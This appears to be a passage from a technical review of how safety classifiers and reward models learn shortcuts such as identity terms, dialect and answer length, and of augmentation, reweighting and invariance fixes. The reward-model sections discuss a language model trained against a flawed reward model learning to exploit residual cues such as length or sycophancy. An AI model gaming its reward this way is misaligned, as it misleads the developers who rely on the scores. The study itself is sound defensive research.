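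| Filter and test | False alarms without edits | False alarms with edits | Misses without edits | Misses with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

The graph suggests why false alarms rose in three of the four comparisons. Removing the word "women" is an easy way to make a sexist post harmless. The intended label then determines whether the word appears, which adds an arrow from the label to the identity term. Because only the sexist originals keep the term, it predicts sexism better than before.

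Sen and colleagues expected something like this because they had found in 2021 that models trained on label edits gave more weight to identity terms. Filters trained only on edits to such terms tended to have the most false alarms. They explained the exception in the last row after seeing the results. Most of the hate speech edits changed emotional words rather than identity terms, which may have taught the filter that sentences like "I absolutely adore Muslims" are harmless.

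However, the filters may have raised more false alarms partly because they flagged more of everything. On tweets, the sexism filter's false alarms rose by 21 percentage points, but the share of sexist tweets it caught also rose by 31 points. Comparing the filters at thresholds where they miss the same number of sexist tweets would show whether the shortcut had grown. The comparison between types of edit is stronger evidence, because hate speech filters trained only on identity-term edits had more false alarms without a higher F1 score.

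Counterfactual edits by language models are cheaper than edits by people but less reliable. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) trained filters on edits by people, ChatGPT and two smaller models. On hate speech from sources outside the training data, people's edits worked best and ChatGPT's worked nearly as well. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best.

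Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 edits per model and task. ChatGPT had failed to change the label in 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate speech edits. Edits made up half of the hate speech training data, so about a fifth of its labels may have been wrong. The filter trained on it still did better on data from other sources than one trained without edits. Current language models probably make fewer such mistakes, but their edits could still strengthen the identity shortcut, because adding an identity term was a common way to make a harmless post hateful.

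### Swapping identity terms

Attribute edits should be safer here because they directly break the link between the term and the label. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) tested these edits in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, using small neural networks trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They measured how much a harmless comment's toxicity score changed on average when they replaced one identity term with another.

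| Training method | Terms swapped in training | Terms not swapped in training | Score for "Some people are gay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 |
| Augmentation with swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 |
| Penalty for different scores on swapped copies | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 |

Augmentation barely helped, and on artificial harmless sentences the average change grew from 0.180 to 0.226. The penalty, an invariance method, nearly eliminated the differences for the terms it covered but reduced them much less for other terms.

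This may be partly because adding one counterfactual copy of each comment only weakens the association between a term and toxicity. Suppose that 58% of comments containing "gay" are toxic, as in the Wikipedia data above, compared with 10% of comments containing each of 34 other terms, and that all the terms are equally common. If every comment gets one copy with the same label and a randomly chosen different term, 34% of the comments with "gay" are still toxic, compared with about 11% for the other terms. Removing the association completely would take many copies of each comment, or weights that balance the terms.

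Some swaps of identity terms also change whether a sentence is an insult. Garg and colleagues contrast "That's so gay" with "That's so straight". The second sentence should not get the first one's toxic label. The identity term legitimately influences harm here, so copying the label wrongly removes the arrow from the term to harm in the causal graph.

With the strong penalty shown in the table, the model missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the standard model had caught. One of the researchers judged that the toxicity of 27 of them depended on the particular term. Applying the penalty only to harmless comments didn't solve the problem, because the model came to treat the terms as nearly interchangeable in toxic comments too.

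Word lists also produce strange sentences. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) made copies of 2,649 Dutch posts with the group terms swapped in four ways, two of them with a language model. One of the other methods turned "coming out as female" into "coming out as young", and a dictionary of group terms turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina". Some swaps also broke the grammar, because Dutch adjectives change their endings to match the noun.

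The swaps still raised accuracy, from 75% to between 77% and 79%. The share of "offensive" verdicts that were right rose from 63% to at least 76%, but the share of offensive posts the filter caught fell from 91% to about 80%. The copies made with a language model gave no clear advantage over those made with the dictionary. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the swaps from the effect of a different amount of training data.

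Language models can rewrite references to a group that a word list would miss. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) asked one to rewrite a comment about headscarves and Muslim women so that it was "not about Muslims". The model changed the headscarves to yarmulkes and the women to Jewish men. This kept the comment coherent but also changed the gender, so a difference in toxicity scores between the two versions could be due to religion or gender. The researchers filtered the rewrites automatically, had people check them, and used them to test a toxicity filter rather than to train one.

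Recent evidence suggests that developers should swap group terms in hateful posts as well as harmless ones. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current language models as hate speech filters on 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, each filled in for seven groups. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95% on HateCheck. Differences in false alarms between groups largely vanished when the wording was identical. But two models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

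The models' explanations suggest that the gap arises because they read hatred of women as dislike of an individual. One model read "I really can't stand women like you" this way, though it classed the same sentence about other groups as hateful. The gap also appeared for plainer sentences, such as "Women are just so sickening". This matters because the first swap is arguably not quite symmetrical, since people do say such things in personal quarrels. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. Wang and Song audited finished models and trained none, so they did not test the obvious remedy of training on swapped hateful posts.

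### Dialect and the traces of editing

Developers can't change a text's dialect word by word, because dialect affects grammar and spelling as well as vocabulary. Replacing "is" with "be" in "She is studying", for example, changes the meaning, because "She be studying" means in African American English that she studies regularly. Developers can instead rewrite text automatically, but the translations that Mire and colleagues used often sounded unnatural, and those that Kim and colleagues used were more casual than the originals.

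The image filter audit by Kim and colleagues still comes closest to testing dialect augmentation. Adding a small share of dialect prompts to the training data almost eliminated the gap in false alarms, but GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing. The filters may have learned to handle GPT-5.4's imitation of each dialect, and only a test on prompts written by native speakers could rule this out.

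Even human edits leave traces. In the film review study, BERT could tell edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. If all the edited texts have the same label, these traces become a new shortcut. The sexism data had this flaw because crowdworkers had only turned sexist posts into harmless ones.

Editing in both directions doesn't fully remove the shortcut if the filter can tell edits from originals. In the chess example, half of all chess posts are harmful after augmentation, but the figure is still 80% among the originals and 20% among the edits. A filter that recognised edits perfectly could therefore keep using chess as a cue in real posts. If it distinguished edits from originals with 77.3% accuracy, then among the posts it classified as originals, 66% of those about chess would be harmful and 34% of those about tennis. Kaushik and colleagues raised this concern. BERT's gains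 on reviews from other sites suggest that the effect was not severe in their case, but edits by a language model with a distinctive style could be easier to recognise than edits by thousands of different people. One precaution is to have the same model rewrite the originals too, without changing their topic or label.

### Tests with current language models

Few controlled tests have measured how training on machine-written edits affects current guard models. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses such edits to pair harmful and harmless examples, but the report doesn't isolate their effect. *SafetyPairs* (2025) reports that pairs of images differing only in what makes one unsafe are useful for training guard models when data is limited. The image editor makes mistakes, so a second model has to check each edit, and the paper doesn't establish why the pairs work so well. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) instead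 rewords responses without changing their meaning, because guard models can be sensitive to phrasing.

The clearest recent test of the causal reasoning comes from outside harm data. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, start from an explicit graph in which the label and the shortcut both influence the text. Instead of retraining the model, they edit each new text so that it appears once with every value of the shortcut, then average the model's predictions. Their graph implies that

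log-odds for the edited text = log-odds from content alone + λ(s)

where s is the value of the shortcut and λ(s) is the logarithm of how much more common that value is under one label than under the other. The shortcut shifts every score by a fixed amount, so averaging over its values ranks texts exactly as content alone would.

In the earlier example with two cues, a post with harmful-looking content had a 94% or a 65% probability of a harmful label, depending on its dialect. Averaging the two gives 80% for either dialect. Content alone would give 85%, so the average is not perfectly calibrated, but the ranking is right.

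Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six language models to tell attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, using data in which gender matched occupation 95% of the time. They then reversed the association in the test data and had Claude Opus change the gender in each biography. Given a random biography from each occupation, the models ranked the two correctly 27% of the time without edits and 91% of the time when the researchers averaged the predictions for the original and edited versions. Weighting the versions by the probability the model assigned to each text raised this to 93%, close to the 94% for models trained on balanced data. The theory implied that a simple average would be nearly enough, but the researchers published the theory and the results together.

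Occupation meets the graph's conditions unusually well because an editor can change names and pronouns without changing what the person does for a living, and both genders appear in both occupations. A moderation filter could use the same method for a topic or an identity term that has no bearing on harm, but it would need an editing step and several predictions per post. The method would fail on "That's so gay" because the editor would replace the word that makes the post insulting.

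## Do invariance and reweighting methods make safety filters more robust?

Counterfactual augmentation requires someone to write or check new texts. Developers can instead keep the texts they have and change how training counts errors. Researchers have mostly studied four ways to do this. They differ in what the developer must know in advance and in which causal graphs they suit.

### Four training objectives

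Invariant risk minimisation needs data from several sources, such as different forums. It divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns a text into features, and an output layer w, which turns the features into a score. The same output layer must then be the best possible one in every source. Adragna, Creager and colleagues, in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), set out the objective:

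minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), provided that w is optimal for Φ in every source e

Here Rₑ is the average loss in source e. This is too hard to solve directly, so in practice developers fix w at 1 and add a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1)²]

If the slope isn't zero, scaling all the scores up or down would lower the loss in that source, so the output layer isn't optimal there.

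Suppose an identity term matches the label in 80% of comments from one source and 90% from another, while a cue based on the comment's content matches it in 75% from both. The ideal weight for the identity term is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first source and 2.20 in the second, so no single output layer is ideal for both. The ideal weight for the content cue is 1.10 in each. Ordinary training limited to one cue would still select the identity term, because a compromise weight of 1.73 gives an average loss of 0.42, compared with 0.56 for the content cue. The invariance penalty on that compromise is only 0.0075 per source when λ = 1, so λ has to exceed about 19 before training selects the content cue.

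Worst-group training, usually called group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO, divides the training data into groups, normally one for each combination of label and attribute. Its objective is to

minimise the largest average loss of any group

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) gives each group a weight and multiplies it by e^(0.001 × the group's loss) after every batch. If one group's loss stays at 1.0 and another's at 0.2, the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's grows by a factor of 2.2 over 1,000 batches.

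A large network can fit every training example, which leaves the method no worst group to improve, although some groups will still do badly on new data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks*, which introduced the method for such networks, therefore combined it with strong regularisation, which limits how closely the network fits its training data. Worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across three tasks.

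Reweighting sets the weights before training. With N examples in G groups, an example from a group of size n gets the weight N/(G · n), so every group contributes equally to the loss and the attribute no longer predicts the label.

In last-layer retraining, the developer first trains the whole network as usual, then freezes the earlier layers and fits a new last layer on a smaller set of examples in which all groups are the same size.

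| Method | What the developer must know | What it assumes about the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimisation | The source of each training example | Harmful content predicts the label equally well in every source, and the shortcut does not |
| Worst-group training | The group of each training example | The groups capture the shortcut, and the recorded labels are right in each group |
| Reweighting | The group of each training example | As above, and every group is large enough to represent its members |
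| Last-layer retraining | The groups in a smaller set | As for reweighting, and the network already represents harmful content |

A method can fail if the causal graph differs from the one the method assumes, as can the signatures developers use to choose a penalty.

### Results on CivilComments

These methods are usually tested on CivilComments. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, contains 450,000 comments on online news articles. Annotators marked each comment for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. Each identity has a toxic and a non-toxic group, which makes 16 groups. A second version merges the identities, leaving four groups. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) gives the sizes of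 these four groups in the training data. The last column is calculated with the reweighting formula.

| Group | Training comments | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| No identity, non-toxic | 148,486 | 0.45 |
| Identity, non-toxic | 90,337 | 0.75 |
| No identity, toxic | 12,731 | 5.29 |
| Identity, toxic | 17,784 | 3.79 |

About 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others.

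The most recent broad comparison comes from Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, who used the 16 groups. The next table puts their figures beside those in Zhou and Zhu, who took theirs from earlier work:

| Method | Worst group, Jo and colleagues | Average, Jo and colleagues | Worst group, Zhou and Zhu | Average, Zhou and Zhu |
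|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.6% | 92.1% | 57.4% | 92.6% |
| Worst-group training | 69.0% | 89.9% | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 58.0% | 92.0% | 70.1% | 87.2% |
| Training twice, with more weight on the first model's errors | 69.3% | 91.1% | 69.3% | 91.1% |

The best of the eleven special methods in Jo and colleagues' comparison reached 72.9% on the worst group and 90.9% on average. Most of the methods gain 10 to 14 points on the worst group and lose a few points on average.

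The two figures for last-layer retraining are 12 points apart. Jo and colleagues list a version that uses the training set's groups. The network has already fitted those examples, which may leave a new last layer little to correct. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining helped substantially only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. They varied the balance of groups in both training and retraining, from minority groups 5% the size of the majority ones to equal sizes. Their experiments didn't support their initial suspicion that held-out examples were useful because the network hadn't seen them.

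Balancing the data isn't always enough. Last-layer retraining worked well on CivilComments with the groups that Ravuru and Srivastava's program found automatically, but on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, they found that it lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%. Zhou and Zhu cite 74.7% for the same method on MNLI, so the details of the procedure evidently matter a lot.

Higher worst-group accuracy on CivilComments doesn't prove that a filter relies less on identity terms. Toxic comments are rare in the dataset, so an ordinary filter may do badly on a toxic group simply because it flags too few comments. In that case, any method that gives toxic comments more weight will help. Training twice does as well as worst-group training without using group labels for its training data. Testing the filters on comments with the identity term swapped would show how much of the gain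 comes from relying less on those terms.

### What better ranking costs

Surana trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 comments from the same source and looked at how it ranked them. The table shows the results for comments that mention white people:

| Measure | Ordinary | Reweighting | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a toxic comment without an identity outranks a harmless one about white people | 78.0% | 88.4% | 86.6% |
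| Chance that a toxic comment about white people outranks a harmless one without an identity | 94.8% | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| Harmless comments about white people scored above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |

The first two rows are what we would expect if training had removed a penalty for mentioning white people. Comments about white people moved down the ranking whether or not they were toxic, and the filters got no better at telling the toxic ones from the harmless ones.

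The last row shows a more serious problem. A platform that automatically removes everything scored above 0.9 would delete about 20 times as many harmless comments about white people after either repair as before. This is probably partly because reweighting makes the training data look about half toxic, when only 8% of the comments are, so the scores no longer match real frequencies. Rare groups also get very large weights, which could push the scores of similar harmless comments to extremes.

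Moderation systems often send uncertain cases to people, which works only if the filter is less confident when it is wrong. When Surana's ordinary filter set aside the 30% of comments with the lowest confidence scores, its error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. With worst-group training, the error rate on the remaining comments rose as the filter set more aside. The test set had only 276 comments about white people, and Surana didn't report how much the results varied between training runs. A developer should still check calibration before adopting either method, because worst-group accuracy doesn't measure it.

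### When the invariant cue is comment length

Adragna and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation on toxicity in 2020. They built two training sources from news comments in which mention of an identity agreed with the toxic label 80% and 90% of the time. In the test data, the two agreed only 10% of the time. The models were logistic regressions on fixed numerical summaries of the comments. The table gives their accuracy, first on data like the training sources and then on the reversed data:

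| Identity | Ordinary, similar data | Invariant, similar data | Ordinary, reversed | Invariant, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

The invariant method helped for three of the four identities, but its accuracy stayed well below the 80% that the researchers estimated for a model that ignored identity. It did reduce reliance on identity. When the researchers added a marker for mentions of Black people to the input, accuracy on the reversed data fell by 9 points with ordinary training and by 2 points with the invariant method.

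These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers used the reversed data to help choose the training settings, including the strength of the penalty. A developer who doesn't know how the association will change can't do that.

The researchers then asked what the invariant models were using instead of identity. They represented each comment by either the sum or the average of its word vectors. Both point in the same direction, but only the sum tends to grow with the length of the comment. The invariant models were 62.3% accurate on the reversed data when they used sums, but with averages they were 50% accurate on both kinds of data, which is no better than guessing. The researchers concluded that the invariant cue was probably comment length.

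Length doesn't make a comment toxic, so the method had replaced one shortcut with another. The researchers had built both sources from the same collection of news comments, and length apparently predicted toxicity about equally well in each, so the penalty didn't discourage its use. They discovered this after training, but could have predicted it from a graph that included length as a variable. The penalty won't discourage the use of any cue whose link with the label is the same in every source. A filter that relies on length would probably do worse on a platform such as Twitter, which limits the length of posts.

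*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) introduces a later invariance method, which encourages updates that would help in all sources at once. The method beat the best *WILDS* baseline by 4 points on worst-group accuracy in CivilComments, and its average accuracy was close to that of ordinary training.

Zhou and Zhu proposed a causal regulariser, a penalty meant to make the model rely on causes of the label. They trained BERT, then retrained its last layer with more weight on the kinds of examples it got wrong. The penalty switches off one internal feature at a time and uses the change in output to estimate how necessary and sufficient that feature is. The method reached 70.7% accuracy on the worst group, slightly above the other methods in their comparison. But they ran it only once, and its 0.6-point lead over last-layer retraining is smaller than the usual variation between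 runs. The method's average accuracy, 90.0%, was lower than that of ordinary training or training twice.

"Causal" has two meanings here. Bansal and Sharma's regulariser, described earlier, estimates how a word affects the recorded label. Zhou and Zhu's regulariser measures how an internal feature affects the model's own prediction, and a shortcut can have a large effect on that prediction. On restaurant reviews with a planted link between writing style and rating, their causal penalty alone raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0% to 85.8%. The full method reached 88.7%, so most of the improvement depended on combining the penalty with the other steps.

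### Can these methods repair biased labels?

If annotators react to dialect, the path dialect → text → recorded label exists in every source labelled by similar people. Dialect then predicts the label in all of these sources, so invariant risk minimisation is unlikely to discard it.

Worst-group training can make a filter worse when the labels are wrong. In graph A, the earlier example in which annotators over-flag one dialect, 180 of the 270 posts marked harmful in dialect 1 are harmless. A perfect filter would match only 33% of the labels in that group, so worst-group training would push the filter towards the annotators' mistakes. Reweighting has a similar problem because it balances the table without correcting any labels.

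Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) provide the best available evidence in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, although they tested other methods. They trained RoBERTa on the 2018 Twitter dataset in which African American English is correlated with the label "abusive". In one method, they trained the filter alongside a simple model that saw only the suspect cue, such as swear words or dialect, and then discarded the simple model. This encourages the filter to learn what the cue can't explain. In other methods, they kept only a third of the data, for example the tweets that were hardest for a model to classify.

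For comparison, the researchers also changed some labels. They used GPT-3 to rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on tweets in African American English.

| Training | False alarms on tweets with swear words | False alarms on African American English | Gap in flagging between Black and white authors |
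|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.7% | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
| With a simple model of the cue | 43.7% | 16.1% | 5.1 points |
| On a random third of the data | 67.2% | 16.7% | 5.0 points |
| On the hardest third of the data | 62.0% | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
| On corrected labels | not reported | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

Training with a simple model of the cue worked much better for swear words than for dialect, but it lowered overall accuracy from 94.2% to 89.7% and raised false alarms on harmless identity terms from 10.2% to 14.0%. For dialect, the method narrowed the gap between authors no more than randomly discarding two thirds of the data did. Correcting the labels narrowed it by about a third.

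The causal graph may explain this. A swear word is a separate cue that a simple model can capture, while dialect affects grammar and spelling throughout a tweet and may have affected the labels. But Zhou and colleagues did not set out to test this explanation. Their relabelling could only change toxic labels to harmless ones, and only in one dialect, so fewer false alarms in that dialect were almost guaranteed. They agreed with 84% of a sample of the changes, which suggests that some abusive tweets were wrongly relabelled as harmless. They don't report whether the filter missed more abuse in the dialect. GPT-3 also removed some of the swearing along with the dialect, so the relabelling may have reduced the effect of swear words too.

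The false-alarm rates also depend on recorded labels, which may be biased. The comparison between Black and white authors doesn't use those labels, but it assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

Invariance can sometimes help with biased labels. A filter that ignored dialect would treat the same message alike in both dialects, even if annotators hadn't. As with copies rewritten into the other dialect, this spreads the annotators' mistakes evenly without removing them. Even this requires the developer to name dialect as the attribute to ignore, because comparing sources won't reveal it.

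Jo and colleagues' image experiments show that a small set of correct labels can help reweighting work despite label errors. Their method gives a training image more weight the more closely it resembles correctly labelled images of the same class from underrepresented groups. When they flipped 60% of the labels in the minority groups of a dataset of bird photographs, their method still reached 78.3% accuracy on the worst group, while a competing method designed for noisy labels fell to 7.5%. However, random flips are easier to detect than annotators' consistent reaction to dialect, and the researchers did not run this test on text. Their method also needs reference examples with trustworthy labels, which for dialect would mean paying annotators who know it.

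### The case for ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) compared methods for making models work on data from new sources. Qiao and Low (2024) recount in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that none of these methods clearly outperformed ordinary training.

Qiao and Low asked whether noisy labels might change this. They analysed a linear model with enough parameters to memorise its mistakes. Suppose a shortcut matches the true label in 90% of 1,000 examples and content matches it perfectly. Without noise, a model using the shortcut has to memorise 100 more exceptions than one using content. If 25% of the labels are flipped at random, the shortcut model has to memorise 300 examples and the content model 250, a difference of only 50. In general, the difference is

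n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

where n is the number of examples, γ is how often the shortcut matches the true label and η is the share of flipped labels. Noise thus makes the shortcut relatively cheaper to learn. Invariant risk minimisation and worst-group training resisted this effect in artificial data, but on real data Qiao and Low found no clear advantage over ordinary training, even after adding noise. They suggest that shortcuts may do less damage in practice than in theory.

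Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) also give theoretical reasons for doubt. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, they showed that the method can fail even in a simple linear model unless there are more training sources than dimensions along which shortcuts vary. With non-linear models, it can fail badly on data that differ enough from the training sources. Adragna and colleagues had two training sources, and a moderation dataset may contain dozens of shortcuts.

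The penalties can also stop a model from learning the task. On a *WILDS* dataset of molecules, average precision was 27.2% with ordinary training, 22.4% with worst-group training and 15.6% with invariant risk minimisation. The invariant model scored nearly as low on its own training data. Each source in that dataset contained fewer than eight molecules on average, so the problem should be smaller when the sources are forums with thousands of posts.

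Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, challenged the more basic idea that models should use only the causes of what they predict. On 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, such as health and employment records, they compared models restricted to causal features with models that used every available feature. The models that used every feature were more accurate on every task, both on familiar data and in new domains.

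This result doesn't transfer directly to safety filters. Many causes of a person's health or income are missing from tabular data, so other features can usefully stand in for them. An annotator who sees only a post can react only to its text, so the text contains far more of what determines the label. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to errors on one group. For example, a filter that penalises a dialect may predict biased labels very accurately in every new domain.

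The negative results are strongest against methods that try to discover stable features by comparing data sources. They are weaker evidence against reweighting known groups, which raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments in several comparisons. Developers who can name the shortcut and label some examples for it are therefore much better placed to make a filter robust than those who know only where their data came from, and a causal graph could help them decide what to label.

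### Larger pretrained models

Pretraining has changed what these methods need to do. Qiao and Low cite work arguing that ordinary training already produces good enough features, so the remaining problem may be how the last layer weights them. Last-layer retraining is based on this idea, and it also takes little compute for large models because most of the network stays frozen.

Switching to a better pretrained model can improve worst-group accuracy almost as much as adding a robustness method. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests on MNLI, replacing BERT with RoBERTa under ordinary training raised worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 71.3%, while the best robustness method for BERT reached 73.9%. Robustness methods still helped RoBERTa, and three of them averaged 77.0%, but last-layer retraining no longer made a clear difference. Switching to RoBERTa didn't solve the problem of identity terms, though,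 since its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was lower than BERT's.

There is little evidence for models of the size that developers now use. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applied worst-group training to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model several hundred times the size of BERT. Standard worst-group training lowered the loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and a modified version cut the average group's loss by a further 34%. But the task was extracting structured information rather than detecting harm, and a lower loss does not always mean fewer errors. The CivilComments results above come mostly from BERT and similar models, so it is still untested whether current guard models show the same gains and calibration problems.

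## Do these corrections work on reward models?

A safety filter mostly classifies texts that people would have written anyway. A reward model is harder to correct, because developers train a language model to write answers that it scores highly. If a corrected reward model still gives slightly higher scores to answers with a certain cue, this training makes such answers more common.

Suppose that after a correction, a cue still adds 0.1 to the reward and is unrelated to anything else that affects it. When two answers are otherwise equal, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the one with the cue a 52.5% chance of winning, so a test on comparisons would barely detect the cue. But in the idealised training described earlier, an optimisation pressure of β = 50 multiplies the odds that an answer has the cue by e⁵, or about 148. If 1% of the starting model's answers have the cue, 60% of the trained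 model's answers will. Real training usually stops before reaching this ideal.

A reward model's accuracy on comparisons is an unreliable guide to how well a language model will do after training on its scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a test of ten reward models on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. Their accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results when they only picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 when researchers trained a language model on their scores.

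### Adding comparisons

Some corrections add comparisons in which the cue doesn't predict the choice. In *RRM* (2025), Liu and colleagues paired each prompt with answers to other prompts and labelled the new pairs by the rule that an answer to a different prompt loses. Long off-topic answers lose as often as short ones, so length shouldn't predict the winner in these pairs. If longer answers win 65% of the original comparisons and 50% of an equal number of new ones, they win 57.5% overall. With ten new pairs for every original, they win 51.4%.

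*Reward Bias Substitution* notes that this is guaranteed to remove the arrow from cue to label only if the assumed causal graph and the rule are correct. The rule is doubtful for safety data, because a plain refusal answers one harmful request about as well as another. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists an RRM reward model at 84.2% on RewardBench but no standard reward model built on the same language model, so the gain from RRM is unclear.

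In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) start from an explicit causal graph. It divides an answer's attributes into a few that determine quality, such as factuality and relevance, and a large, unknown set that doesn't, such as length and formatting. They assume that true quality depends only on the question and the first set, and that this dependence would hold for other annotators or answering models. They rely on a language model to name the attributes in the first set.

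The language model then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these attributes, and the better version is labeled as preferred. Such rewrites can also change irrelevant attributes. For example, a clearer answer may be longer. The researchers therefore pair the same two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answer helps with that question, so the reward model should learn not to reward the extra length by itself. This method doesn't require developers to list the shortcuts in advance.

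However, a flexible reward model could fit both kinds of example by giving length no weight when both answers are off topic and still rewarding it when they are relevant. The graph also treats the irrelevant attributes as a single group, so it can't represent a link between, say, length and confidence.

On RewardBench, the method raised average accuracy by up to 5.4 points, with gains of up to 13.2 points on safety and 7.2 on reasoning. It also helped the reward model pick the best of N answers, and the advantage held as N grew. This is encouraging because larger samples are more likely to contain unusual answers that exploit a reward model. However, picking among existing answers puts less optimization pressure on the reward model than training against it does.

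### Penalising known cues

Ye and colleagues instead measure several cues and discourage the reward model from using them. Their method, PRISM, counts characters and the variety of words, and asks GPT-4o to rate attributes such as sycophancy. Its loss for a comparison is roughly

−log σ(Δr − λ₁K) + λ₂ · Σⱼ (correlation of reward with cue j)²

where Δr is the winning answer's reward minus the losing one's, and K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar cues and close to 0 when they differ. The first term asks for a larger margin when cues can't explain the choice. But λ₁ never exceeded 0.1. At that value, an undecided reward model learns only about 5% more from a pair with identical cues than from one with very different cues, so the second term probably does most of the work.

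Like the penalties for safety filters, the second term can discard useful information, because thorough answers tend to be longer. The attributes GPT-4o rated also included helpfulness, which a reward model should presumably track.

PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench. A standard reward model built on the same language model averaged 84.7% across the benchmark's categories, and the best competing correction scored 87.0%.

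*DynaCF* uses counterfactual examples to decide how much each comparison should count. Before training, fixed rules produce versions of the winning answer with plainer formatting, less padding or a more neutral tone. During training, the method measures how far each edit changes the winning answer's margin over the losing one:

sensitivity = average change in margin + μ · share of edits that reverse the choice

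weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

If the margin is 1.2 for the original answer and 0.5 after the formatting is removed, the pair gets a weight of 0.3. The edited answers never become training examples. An edit that removes useful content also lowers the weight, though automatic checks reject edits that change too much.

The correction's effect depended on when these measurements were made. For the smaller of two reward models, accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark was 69.0% without the correction, 73.1% when the weights were updated continually during training, and 66.4% when they were computed once, before training. An untrained reward model's scores don't show which cues it will come to rely on. A forecast from a causal graph doesn't use those scores, so this result isn't evidence against such forecasts. It does show that a correction based on wrong guesses about which comparisons are risky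 can be worse than no correction.

RM-Bench also tests directly for shortcuts, using comparisons in which length and formatting favour the better answer, are matched, or favour the worse answer. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three. The last column below is the first column minus the third.

| Reward model | Style favours better answer | Style matched | Style favours worse answer | Gap |
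|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| URM, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 31.0 |
| PRISM, Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 76.3% | 46.9% | 43.7 |
| Standard, Qwen3 4B | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 50.0 |
| DynaCF, Qwen3 4B | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 41.1 |
| Standard, Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 40.5 |
| DynaCF, Qwen3 8B | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 36.0 |

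DynaCF narrowed the gap but left most of it. PRISM's gap was no smaller than that of Skywork, a widely used reward model, although the two were trained on different data. Yet Ye and colleagues report that PRISM's scores barely correlated with length, tone or sycophancy on the same benchmark. They apparently computed these correlations over answers to all prompts together, whereas each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. They also did not check formatting.

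Ye and colleagues then used PRISM to select answers and to train language models, and reported higher win rates than with a standard reward model. The DynaCF researchers didn't train a language model on their rewards.

### Separating causes from cues inside the model

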